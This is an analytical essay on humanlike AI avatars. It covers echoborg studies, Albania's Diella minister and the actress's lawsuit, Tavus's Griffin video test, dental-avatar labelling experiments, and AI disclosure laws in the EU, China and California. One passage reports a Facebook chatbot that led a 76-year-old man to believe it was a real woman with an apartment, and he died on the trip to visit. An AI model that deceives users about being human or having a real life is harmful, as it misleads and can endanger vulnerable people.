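Researchers running avatar experiments can't easily separate participants' reactions to a human appearance from any reaction to flaws in the animation. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, avoided this problem by using a real human body. They adapted a method from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in the late 1970s had people listen through an earpiece and repeat a hidden speaker's words almost at once. Teachers interviewed 11- and 12-year-old children who were repeating Milgram's words, and didn't notice. Corti and Gillespie replaced the hidden speaker with a chatbot and called the combination of chatbot and human an "echoborg".

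In two of the three experiments, participants talked aloud for ten minutes while a researcher in another room typed what they said into the chatbot. Half the participants read the chatbot's replies on a screen. The others sat about six feet from a young woman who heard the replies through a hidden earpiece and spoke them. The other experiment was a Turing test in which participants typed their messages and either read the replies or heard two women speak them, one for each partner. Participants who heard the women knew that the women were only repeating what they heard.

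| What participants were told | What the researchers counted | Text on a screen | Human speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner is a chatbot and the other is human | Identified the human correctly | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| The partner is either relaying a chatbot's words or imitating a chatbot | Thought the partner was imitating one | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| The partner is another participant | Said they had sensed a machine | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

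In the Turing test, the chatbot did not pass as human even with a body, because participants could compare its replies with a real person's. The body did raise the chatbot's average humanness rating from 2.14 to 4.05 out of 10. The human partner's rating was high in both conditions and did not change significantly.

In the second experiment, participants could not tell from the words alone whether they came from a person or a machine, since a person imitating a chatbot would also talk strangely. Most participants who faced a woman speaking the chatbot's replies decided that the words were her own, while most of those who read the same chatbot's replies decided that they came from a machine.

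The third experiment is the closest to an ordinary meeting with a stranger. Of the 20 people who met the woman, 15 thought she was acting or following a script. When asked what the study was about, some suggested shyness, autism or a speech impairment, and others thought it tested how people react when someone breaks social norms. They noticed the conversation was odd but looked for a human explanation. A user could make a similar mistake with a convincing avatar and blame inattention for an irrelevant answer caused by a software fault.

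A generated avatar can't isolate this effect, because people who treat it as a machine may be reacting to either its words or its imperfect face. The woman's face could not reveal the chatbot, so any suspicion had to come from what she said, how long she took to say it, or the setting. In the third experiment, replies took about four to six seconds on average. That delay would make most people wonder whether they were dealing with a computer, but few participants concluded they were.

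People were less comfortable with the woman than with the text, despite her perfectly human appearance. They rated their comfort at 3.44 out of 10 with her and 5.52 with the text, probably because they expect more understanding from someone sitting opposite them. They also rated her no more humanlike than the text, at 2.70 and 2.95, although hardly any of them thought she was voicing a machine. Ratings of human likeness are therefore a poor measure of whether people believe they are dealing with a human.

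The groups were small, and the woman added a voice as well as a body, so the voice alone might have produced some of the effect. The chatbots were also far weaker than current models, which can pass for human in typed messages. The body didn't significantly change how human the real person seemed in the Turing test, so it would probably add less to a good model than it did to those chatbots.

The speakers were strangers to the participants, so the experiments measured the effect of a human body but not of familiarity. Researchers could use the same method to test familiarity by keeping the chatbot and changing the speaker. If half the participants met their own professor and half met a professor from another university, any difference in trust would come from what they knew about the speaker. Using human speakers would also avoid the mismatched voices and stiff faces that troubled Kuch's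 participants.

### Diella, the Albanian minister with an actress's face

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system named Diella as a member of his cabinet. Its job is to oversee the award of government contracts to help fight corruption, according to Reuters' *Albanian actor sues government for using her image as "AI minister"* (2026). Rama promised public tenders "100% free of corruption" in a speech quoted in The European Conservative's *Albanian AI ‘Minister’ Now Under Pressure for Image Rights Theft*. Diella appears as a woman in traditional Albanian dress, with the face and voice of Anila Bisha, a film and theatre actress.

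"Oversee" could mean anything from checking that bids are complete to choosing the winner. Either way, Diella is not independent of the government, because the decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A company that loses a contract therefore has to seek an answer from him and his officials. The avatar makes this harder to see, since government websites list Diella as a minister and it has addressed parliament, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… prima facie*.

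Before Diella became a minister, it was an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online platform, where it helped citizens and businesses obtain official documents. Bisha says she recorded extensive video and audio for that assistant, and that nobody consulted her about the minister role. According to Himara.gr's *Albania's AI Minister in court for impersonation*, she describes a contract with a company called Aleat that covered only the e-Albania assistant and ran until 31 December 2025.

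If she describes the contract correctly, it was in force between September and December 2025, and the dispute over those months is about whether it extended to a minister. From January 2026, the government would have needed a new agreement even for the assistant.

Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that Bisha filed her case at the Administrative Court in Tirana. The defendants include the Council of Ministers and Apel, a state-owned company. Himara.gr also lists the National Information Society Agency as a defendant, and The European Conservative lists Rama. The government denies using Bisha's likeness improperly and calls the lawsuit "nonsense", according to GDN Online. The case was in court as of 23 February, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026).

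Bisha says the role has brought her harassment online and unwanted attention in the street, where people call her Diella. "People who don’t like the prime minister, now they also hate me," she told Reuters. Kuch's team studied whether impressions of a person carry over to a character, but Bisha describes opinions about the character carrying over to her. Rama added to the problem when he announced that Diella, which has Bisha's face, was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for members of parliament.

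### What consent can cover

Guo says that a familiar figure helps students feel at ease, start sooner and take the material seriously. A student who has spent a term with a professor might also find it easier to ask the professor's avatar a basic question than to start again with a stranger. Human presentation in general also has a practical advantage. In *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, Corti and Gillespie (2016) found that people were more likely to try to repair a misunderstanding with an agent presented as human, which helps when the agent has heard "Monday" instead of "Friday".

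The case for using a familiar likeness is strongest when the people affected choose it themselves. Kuch and colleagues approve of voice cloning for people who have lost their speech and want to communicate in a voice they identify with. They can also imagine letting people choose a particular voice for a robot they own. But they discourage familiar voices as a default, especially in education and health care, where users may be vulnerable. Purdue Polytechnic, by contrast, presents education and health care as promising fields for familiar agents.

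The main objection to giving an agent a real person's likeness, even with their consent, is that the audience may think the person stands behind conduct they don't control. An actor who records an advertisement knows every line before the public hears it, but one who licenses their face for a live agent can't know what the agent will say next week, or which bid or train ticket it will recommend.

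Sometimes that inference is reasonable. Suppose that half the tutoring agents on the market are reliable, and that a professor tests each one before lending it her face. If she accepts 80 per cent of the reliable agents and only 10 per cent of the unreliable ones, then

P(reliable | her face) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89

A student is then right to trust an agent more because it has her face. If she lends her face to any company that pays, the probability stays at 0.5, but students who don't know about the arrangement will probably trust the agent just as much. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the value of a likeness as evidence depends on what its owner checked and could refuse. Bisha says she had no chance to refuse the ministerial role.

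Some Muse avatars resemble Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company that makes the agent. He therefore has far more control over how the agent behaves than Bisha has over Diella. Universities have also tried lecturers modelled on famous scientists. In 2024, students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used headsets to watch a computer-generated Albert Einstein explain game theory. Students are unlikely to think that Einstein approved the lecture, but some may trust it more because of him, even though his reputation comes from physics.

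Kuch and colleagues want voice owners to be able to track, change and withdraw their consent, and they say designers should avoid implying that the owner endorses the system. For a live agent, tracking consent would have to include tracking changes to the model. A professor who tested one version and let it use her face has not checked the version that replaces it, so the company should ask her again before using her face for the new one.

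## Whether disclosure corrects the impression

An obvious remedy for a misleading avatar is disclosure, which means telling people they are talking to an AI system. How much this helps depends on what they have misunderstood. Someone selling a used car by video call may mistake an agent for a human buyer. A Muse user who knows it is software may still believe that it is sorry about a wrong booking, or that it compared the fares as carefully as its voice suggests. A user who makes neither mistake may still misjudge what the agent is about to do, for example by expecting a Friday ticket while it fills out the form for Saturday.

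A label can correct the seller's mistake if the seller notices it. It can't help with the Saturday form, because it doesn't show what the agent plans to do and looks the same whichever date the agent has entered. It is less clear whether a label can correct the belief that the agent is sorry. The word "AI" gives the user a reason to doubt that belief, but this user already knew that Muse was an AI.

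### A one-minute call with Griffin

Tavus, a San Francisco company that sells live avatars, introduced a model called Griffin on 1 October 2026. According to Tavus' *Griffin*, 48 per cent of the people who talked with it on a one-minute video call thought it was a real person, compared with at most 2 per cent for earlier systems. Mediasat's *Tavus says its Griffin AI passed a Turing test over video* (2026) gives the counts as 26 of 54 people for Griffin and one of 41 for the company's previous system. With 54 people, the true figure for Griffin could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 61 per cent, but the gap between the two systems is far too large to be chance.

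Griffin can nod, interject or start to answer while the user is still talking, unlike avatars that wait for the user to finish and then pass the words from one program to the next. It can do this because one part follows the user's voice and video and decides more than once a second how to react, while another generates sound and video in pieces of about a third of a second. Griffin can also detect a frown, which Muse cannot.

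The instructions to participants matter as much as the technology. Infobae's *Una IA convenció a la mitad de quienes hablaron con ella* (2026) reports that Tavus told participants they would talk with another participant about what they expected from the year. It asked whether they had suspected anything only at the end of the survey. Infobae objects that this wasn't a Turing test, because the participants, unlike the judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment, were not looking for a machine. Tavus had in effect told people that its avatar was human and counted how many realized within a minute that it wasn't. That is a poor test of whether Griffin could pass as human under close questioning, but the participants were in nearly the same position as the person selling the car.

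More than half the participants said they had never considered that they might not be talking to a person. Most of those who became suspicious did so within 20 seconds. People who answered "human" were on average 79 per cent confident, and people who answered "AI" were 81 per cent confident, so a participant's confidence barely indicated whether they were right.

These figures also weakly suggest that disclosure would work. If "more than half" refers to all 54 participants, at least 28 suspected nothing during the call, yet only 26 later answered "human". In that case, at least two people must have changed their minds when the survey raised the possibility that the caller was an AI. Telling participants this plainly would presumably have changed many more minds.

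In a separate evaluation by Nvidia, the chip maker, a language model graded the avatars out of five. Griffin scored 3.83 for producing the sounds and movements of conversation, against 3.92 for humans, and 3.73 for perceiving the other person's signals, against 4.20 for humans. Griffin is therefore nearly as good as a person at looking attentive, but further behind at understanding the other person's signals. A user who judges its understanding by its nods will overestimate it, and an "AI" badge in the corner of the screen doesn't reveal that gap.

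### Labels on a dentist's avatar

Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026), in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, tested how labeling a video as AI-generated affects people's willingness to follow its advice. In their first experiment, 650 American adults imagined having dental implant surgery and watched a video about how to care for themselves afterwards. The script was the same for everyone, but the speaker was either a real woman, a nearly photorealistic avatar or a cartoonish avatar. Some of those who saw an avatar were also told that AI had generated the video.

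| Average result | Real woman | Realistic avatar | Realistic avatar, labelled | Cartoonish avatar | Cartoonish avatar, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would follow the instructions (1 to 7) | 6.52 | 6.53 | 6.36 | 6.27 | 6.42 |
| Would return to this dentist (1 to 7) | 6.48 | 6.32 | 6.17 | 5.97 | 6.16 |
| Correct answers (out of 5) | 4.69 | 4.59 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 4.52 |

Comprehension did not differ significantly between the groups. Compared with the real woman, only the unlabelled cartoon made people significantly less willing to follow the instructions. Every avatar except the unlabelled realistic one made them significantly less willing to return to the dentist.

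Benadof and colleagues conclude that disclosure made people less willing to return. But they compared the labelled avatars with the real woman, which mixes the effect of the label with the effect of the avatar. Comparing the same avatar with and without the label isolates the label's effect. For the realistic avatar, the label lowered willingness to follow the instructions by 0.17 points and willingness to return by 0.16. For the cartoon, it raised them by 0.16 and 0.19. The published standard errors imply that none of these four differences is statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence that labels make patients less willing to return to a dentist.

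The opposite directions may still reflect a real difference in what the label does. On a realistic avatar, it can reveal to viewers that the avatar is artificial, whereas everyone can see that a cartoon is artificial, so its label may serve as an explanation. Viewers rated the unlabelled cartoon below the real woman for clarity and usefulness, but those differences were no longer significant when the cartoon had a label.

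All the instructions in the videos were correct, so a label that made viewers warier of following them would have done harm. Testing whether labels protect people from bad advice would have required some incorrect instructions, such as the wrong day to start rinsing. Intentions to follow the instructions were also close to the top of the scale in every group, which left little room for them to rise.

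The second experiment, with 256 people, compared a realistic male avatar with a realistic female one and had no labelled version. Women were somewhat more willing to follow the male avatar's instructions (6.69 against 6.37), though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Men showed no clear preference, and comprehension was again unaffected. Viewers may know that neither figure is a person and still respond differently to a male face, and an "AI" label seems unlikely to prevent that.

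### A short label and a longer one

In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared a simple label with a more detailed one. They showed social media posts to 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China, and tracked their eye movements. Some posts had a written reply from an AI account, and others were news items with an AI-generated picture. One group saw no labels, and another saw short ones, such as "AI social bots" after the account's name. The third group also saw a box over that label, which explained that a large language model powered the account's automatic replies.

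The short label raised pupils' trust in the AI account by 0.65 points on the questionnaire's scale and their willingness to interact with it by 0.84. The longer label had no significant effect on either compared with no label, and pupils who saw it trusted the platform less than those who saw the short one. With news pictures, the short label lowered trust in the post, and the longer one made pupils less willing to share it.

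The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra detail, because the longer label on the pictures also asked readers to "carefully discern", and that warning could explain the caution better. The three groups produced only 54 usable questionnaires in total. The pupils also read written posts instead of watching an avatar, and a moving face might draw their eyes away from any label.

Even so, the result for the AI account shows that an honest label can reassure people instead of making them careful. In this experiment, the short label worked best for pupils who used the internet little, while heavy users responded better to the explanation. Chen and colleagues cite other research in which disclosing an AI's identity made customers less likely to buy, so a company whose agent sells things may want its label to be as inconspicuous as the law allows.

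### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is the broadest rule on disclosure. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers must design any system that talks directly with people so that those people are clearly told, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. This duty does not apply if that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026.

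The guidelines are not binding, though Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. According to ravinote (2026), a blog, a May 2026 draft warned against burying the notice in terms and conditions, and did not accept that a humanlike avatar in a virtual environment is obviously artificial. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* lists the forms of notice the draft encouraged, including permanent badges, spoken statements at the start and periodic reminders. If a provider can't tell whether its agent will meet a human, the draft advised instructing the agent to identify itself wherever it is likely to meet one. On that reading, an agent that negotiates to buy a car has to tell the seller that it is an AI, even though the seller never signed up for the service.

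Providers must also mark generated sound, pictures, video and text in a form that software can read. This is the only duty in Article 50 whose date was changed by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* adds that the delay never covered the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

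A deployer that publishes a deepfake, such as a video that passes for a real person, must itself disclose that the deepfake is artificial, even if the person consented to the likeness. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that deployers must also inform people exposed to an emotion recognition system. An avatar that infers emotions from its user's face may therefore need an additional notice.

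China issued its labelling measures in March 2025, and they took effect that September. They require services that generate content to add a label people can see or hear, such as words on the opening frame of a video, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find it. Users who post generated content must declare it. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label but must then take responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for six months.

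In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Providers would have to state prominently that the user is dealing with an AI. They would repeat this in a pop-up when someone first uses the service, logs in again or shows signs of dependence, and would suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. A separate draft on digital humans, from April 2026, proposed a prominent label for the figures themselves.

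California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Companies offering these chatbots must give clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must always tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours during a long conversation. Bots used only for customer service or similar business purposes are exempt. A personal agent with a warm manner and a long memory might be covered, but the law protects the agent's user, so it would do little for other people who deal with the agent, such as someone selling the user a car.

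| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, interactive systems | Provider | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | By the first interaction |
| EU, generated content | Provider | Add a mark that software can read | When the system generates the content |
| EU, deepfakes | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial | By the first exposure |
| China, labelling measures | Services, platforms and people who post | Add visible or audible labels and hidden ones | When they generate or share the content |
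| China, draft on humanlike services | Provider | State that the user is dealing with an AI | At first use, each new login and signs of dependence |
| California, SB 243 | Company offering a companion chatbot | Give a clear notice that it is not human | When a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors |

One clear notice at the start can satisfy the European rule, whereas the Chinese draft and the Californian law also require reminders. A reminder may help someone who has talked to the same face for hours and stopped thinking about what it is. The dental videos and the posts in Henan were far too short to test this.

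### Marks that only software can detect

An invisible watermark is a pattern that a generator adds to its output by altering the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice. Google's SynthID is the best-known example. A matching detector later looks for the pattern, and the result goes to whoever runs the detector, such as a platform checking uploads or a journalist checking a clip.

Watermarks don't inform the person in the conversation, because they are designed to go unnoticed. If the agent haggling over the car has a watermarked face, the seller sees the same face they would have seen without the watermark. Hidden metadata has the same limitation, and it is easier to lose because a screen recording doesn't normally copy it. According to ravinote, the Commission's May draft warned against relying on machine-readable metadata alone to inform people.

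A watermark can still support a disclosure. The video-call program could run the detector during the call and, within a few seconds, put a banner across the picture telling the seller that it shows an avatar. This works only if the avatar's maker adds the watermark, the call program checks for it, and it survives the compression of live video.

It would also change what the seller can conclude when no banner appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 callers are avatars and that the program detects 16 of them. Four of the 84 callers without a banner are then avatars, or just under 5 per cent. The seller is right to be less suspicious of an unmarked caller than before, when 20 per cent of callers were avatars. But those four are likely to include the callers who chose a tool without a watermark because they meant to deceive.

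### Whether a label is enough

The case for requiring only disclosure assumes that a counterfeit person does harm by making people believe it is real. If the seller knows that the buyer is an agent, nobody has been cheated, and banning the human avatar would remove a choice without protecting anyone. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the rules are meant to help people recognise AI and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* stresses that Article 50 requires transparency about AI but does not restrict AI itself.

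Disclosure also preserves much of what is useful about avatars, including the freedom from judgement that some people felt with a virtual interviewer. The labelled avatars in the dental study conveyed the instructions about as well as the real woman. Tavus wants to offer Griffin for rehearsing difficult conversations, where the user wants a realistic reaction and knows from the start that the other party is artificial. The company plans to add notices before it releases the model more widely.

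Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026) argues that no such notice would make these avatars safe, and that companies should not build them at all. Its most persuasive example is an avatar of a dead daughter. Her parents would know what they were talking to, so a label would have no false belief to correct, but the essay's concern is that the avatar could still keep them from grieving and moving on. The essay is less persuasive when it denies that an avatar indistinguishable from a person could ever have a legitimate use, since rehearsing a difficult conversation seems to be one.

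Fraud is the other main argument for limits. A swindler won't switch on the label, and Infobae points out that Tavus treats seeming human and being able to deceive as a single capability. Controlling who can use the model matters more against fraud than any notice to the public. Griffin can copy a voice from a ten-second recording, so requiring proof of the speaker's consent would stop some swindlers before the call began, but not those with access to another company's model.

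A ban on realistic faces would miss some of the worst cases. Protos' *Tavus call bot sparks AI scam, psychosis fears* recalls a 76-year-old man who in 2025 mistook a Facebook chatbot for a real woman and set out to visit her apartment in New York. He fell on the way and died some days later. The chatbot had communicated only in text. A rule against chatbots claiming to have an apartment or inviting people to it would have addressed the danger more directly than a rule about faces. The Chinese draft on humanlike services contains limits of this general kind, which would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control them psychologically or get them addicted.

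Limits on an avatar's behaviour could also help users who know they are talking to an AI but still credit it with feelings. For instance, a company could stop its avatar from looking hurt when someone cancels a subscription, which would help even users who never read the notice. Preventing a wrong booking would require a different change, such as making the agent display the date before it fills out the form, because neither an "AI" badge nor a cartoon face would show users that the agent had chosen Saturday.

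Requiring plainly artificial faces would be a milder limit than a ban. Such a face works as a label that the user can't scroll past, and a seller on the other end of a call sees it too. In the dental experiment, the cartoon without a label scored lower than the realistic avatar without one, by about a quarter of a point on following the instructions and a third of a point on returning to the dentist. With labels, the two avatars were within 0.06 points of each other on both questions. Where the law already requires a label, a dentist might lose very little by using the cartoon, though a short video about sore gums is an easier test than an hour of conversation.
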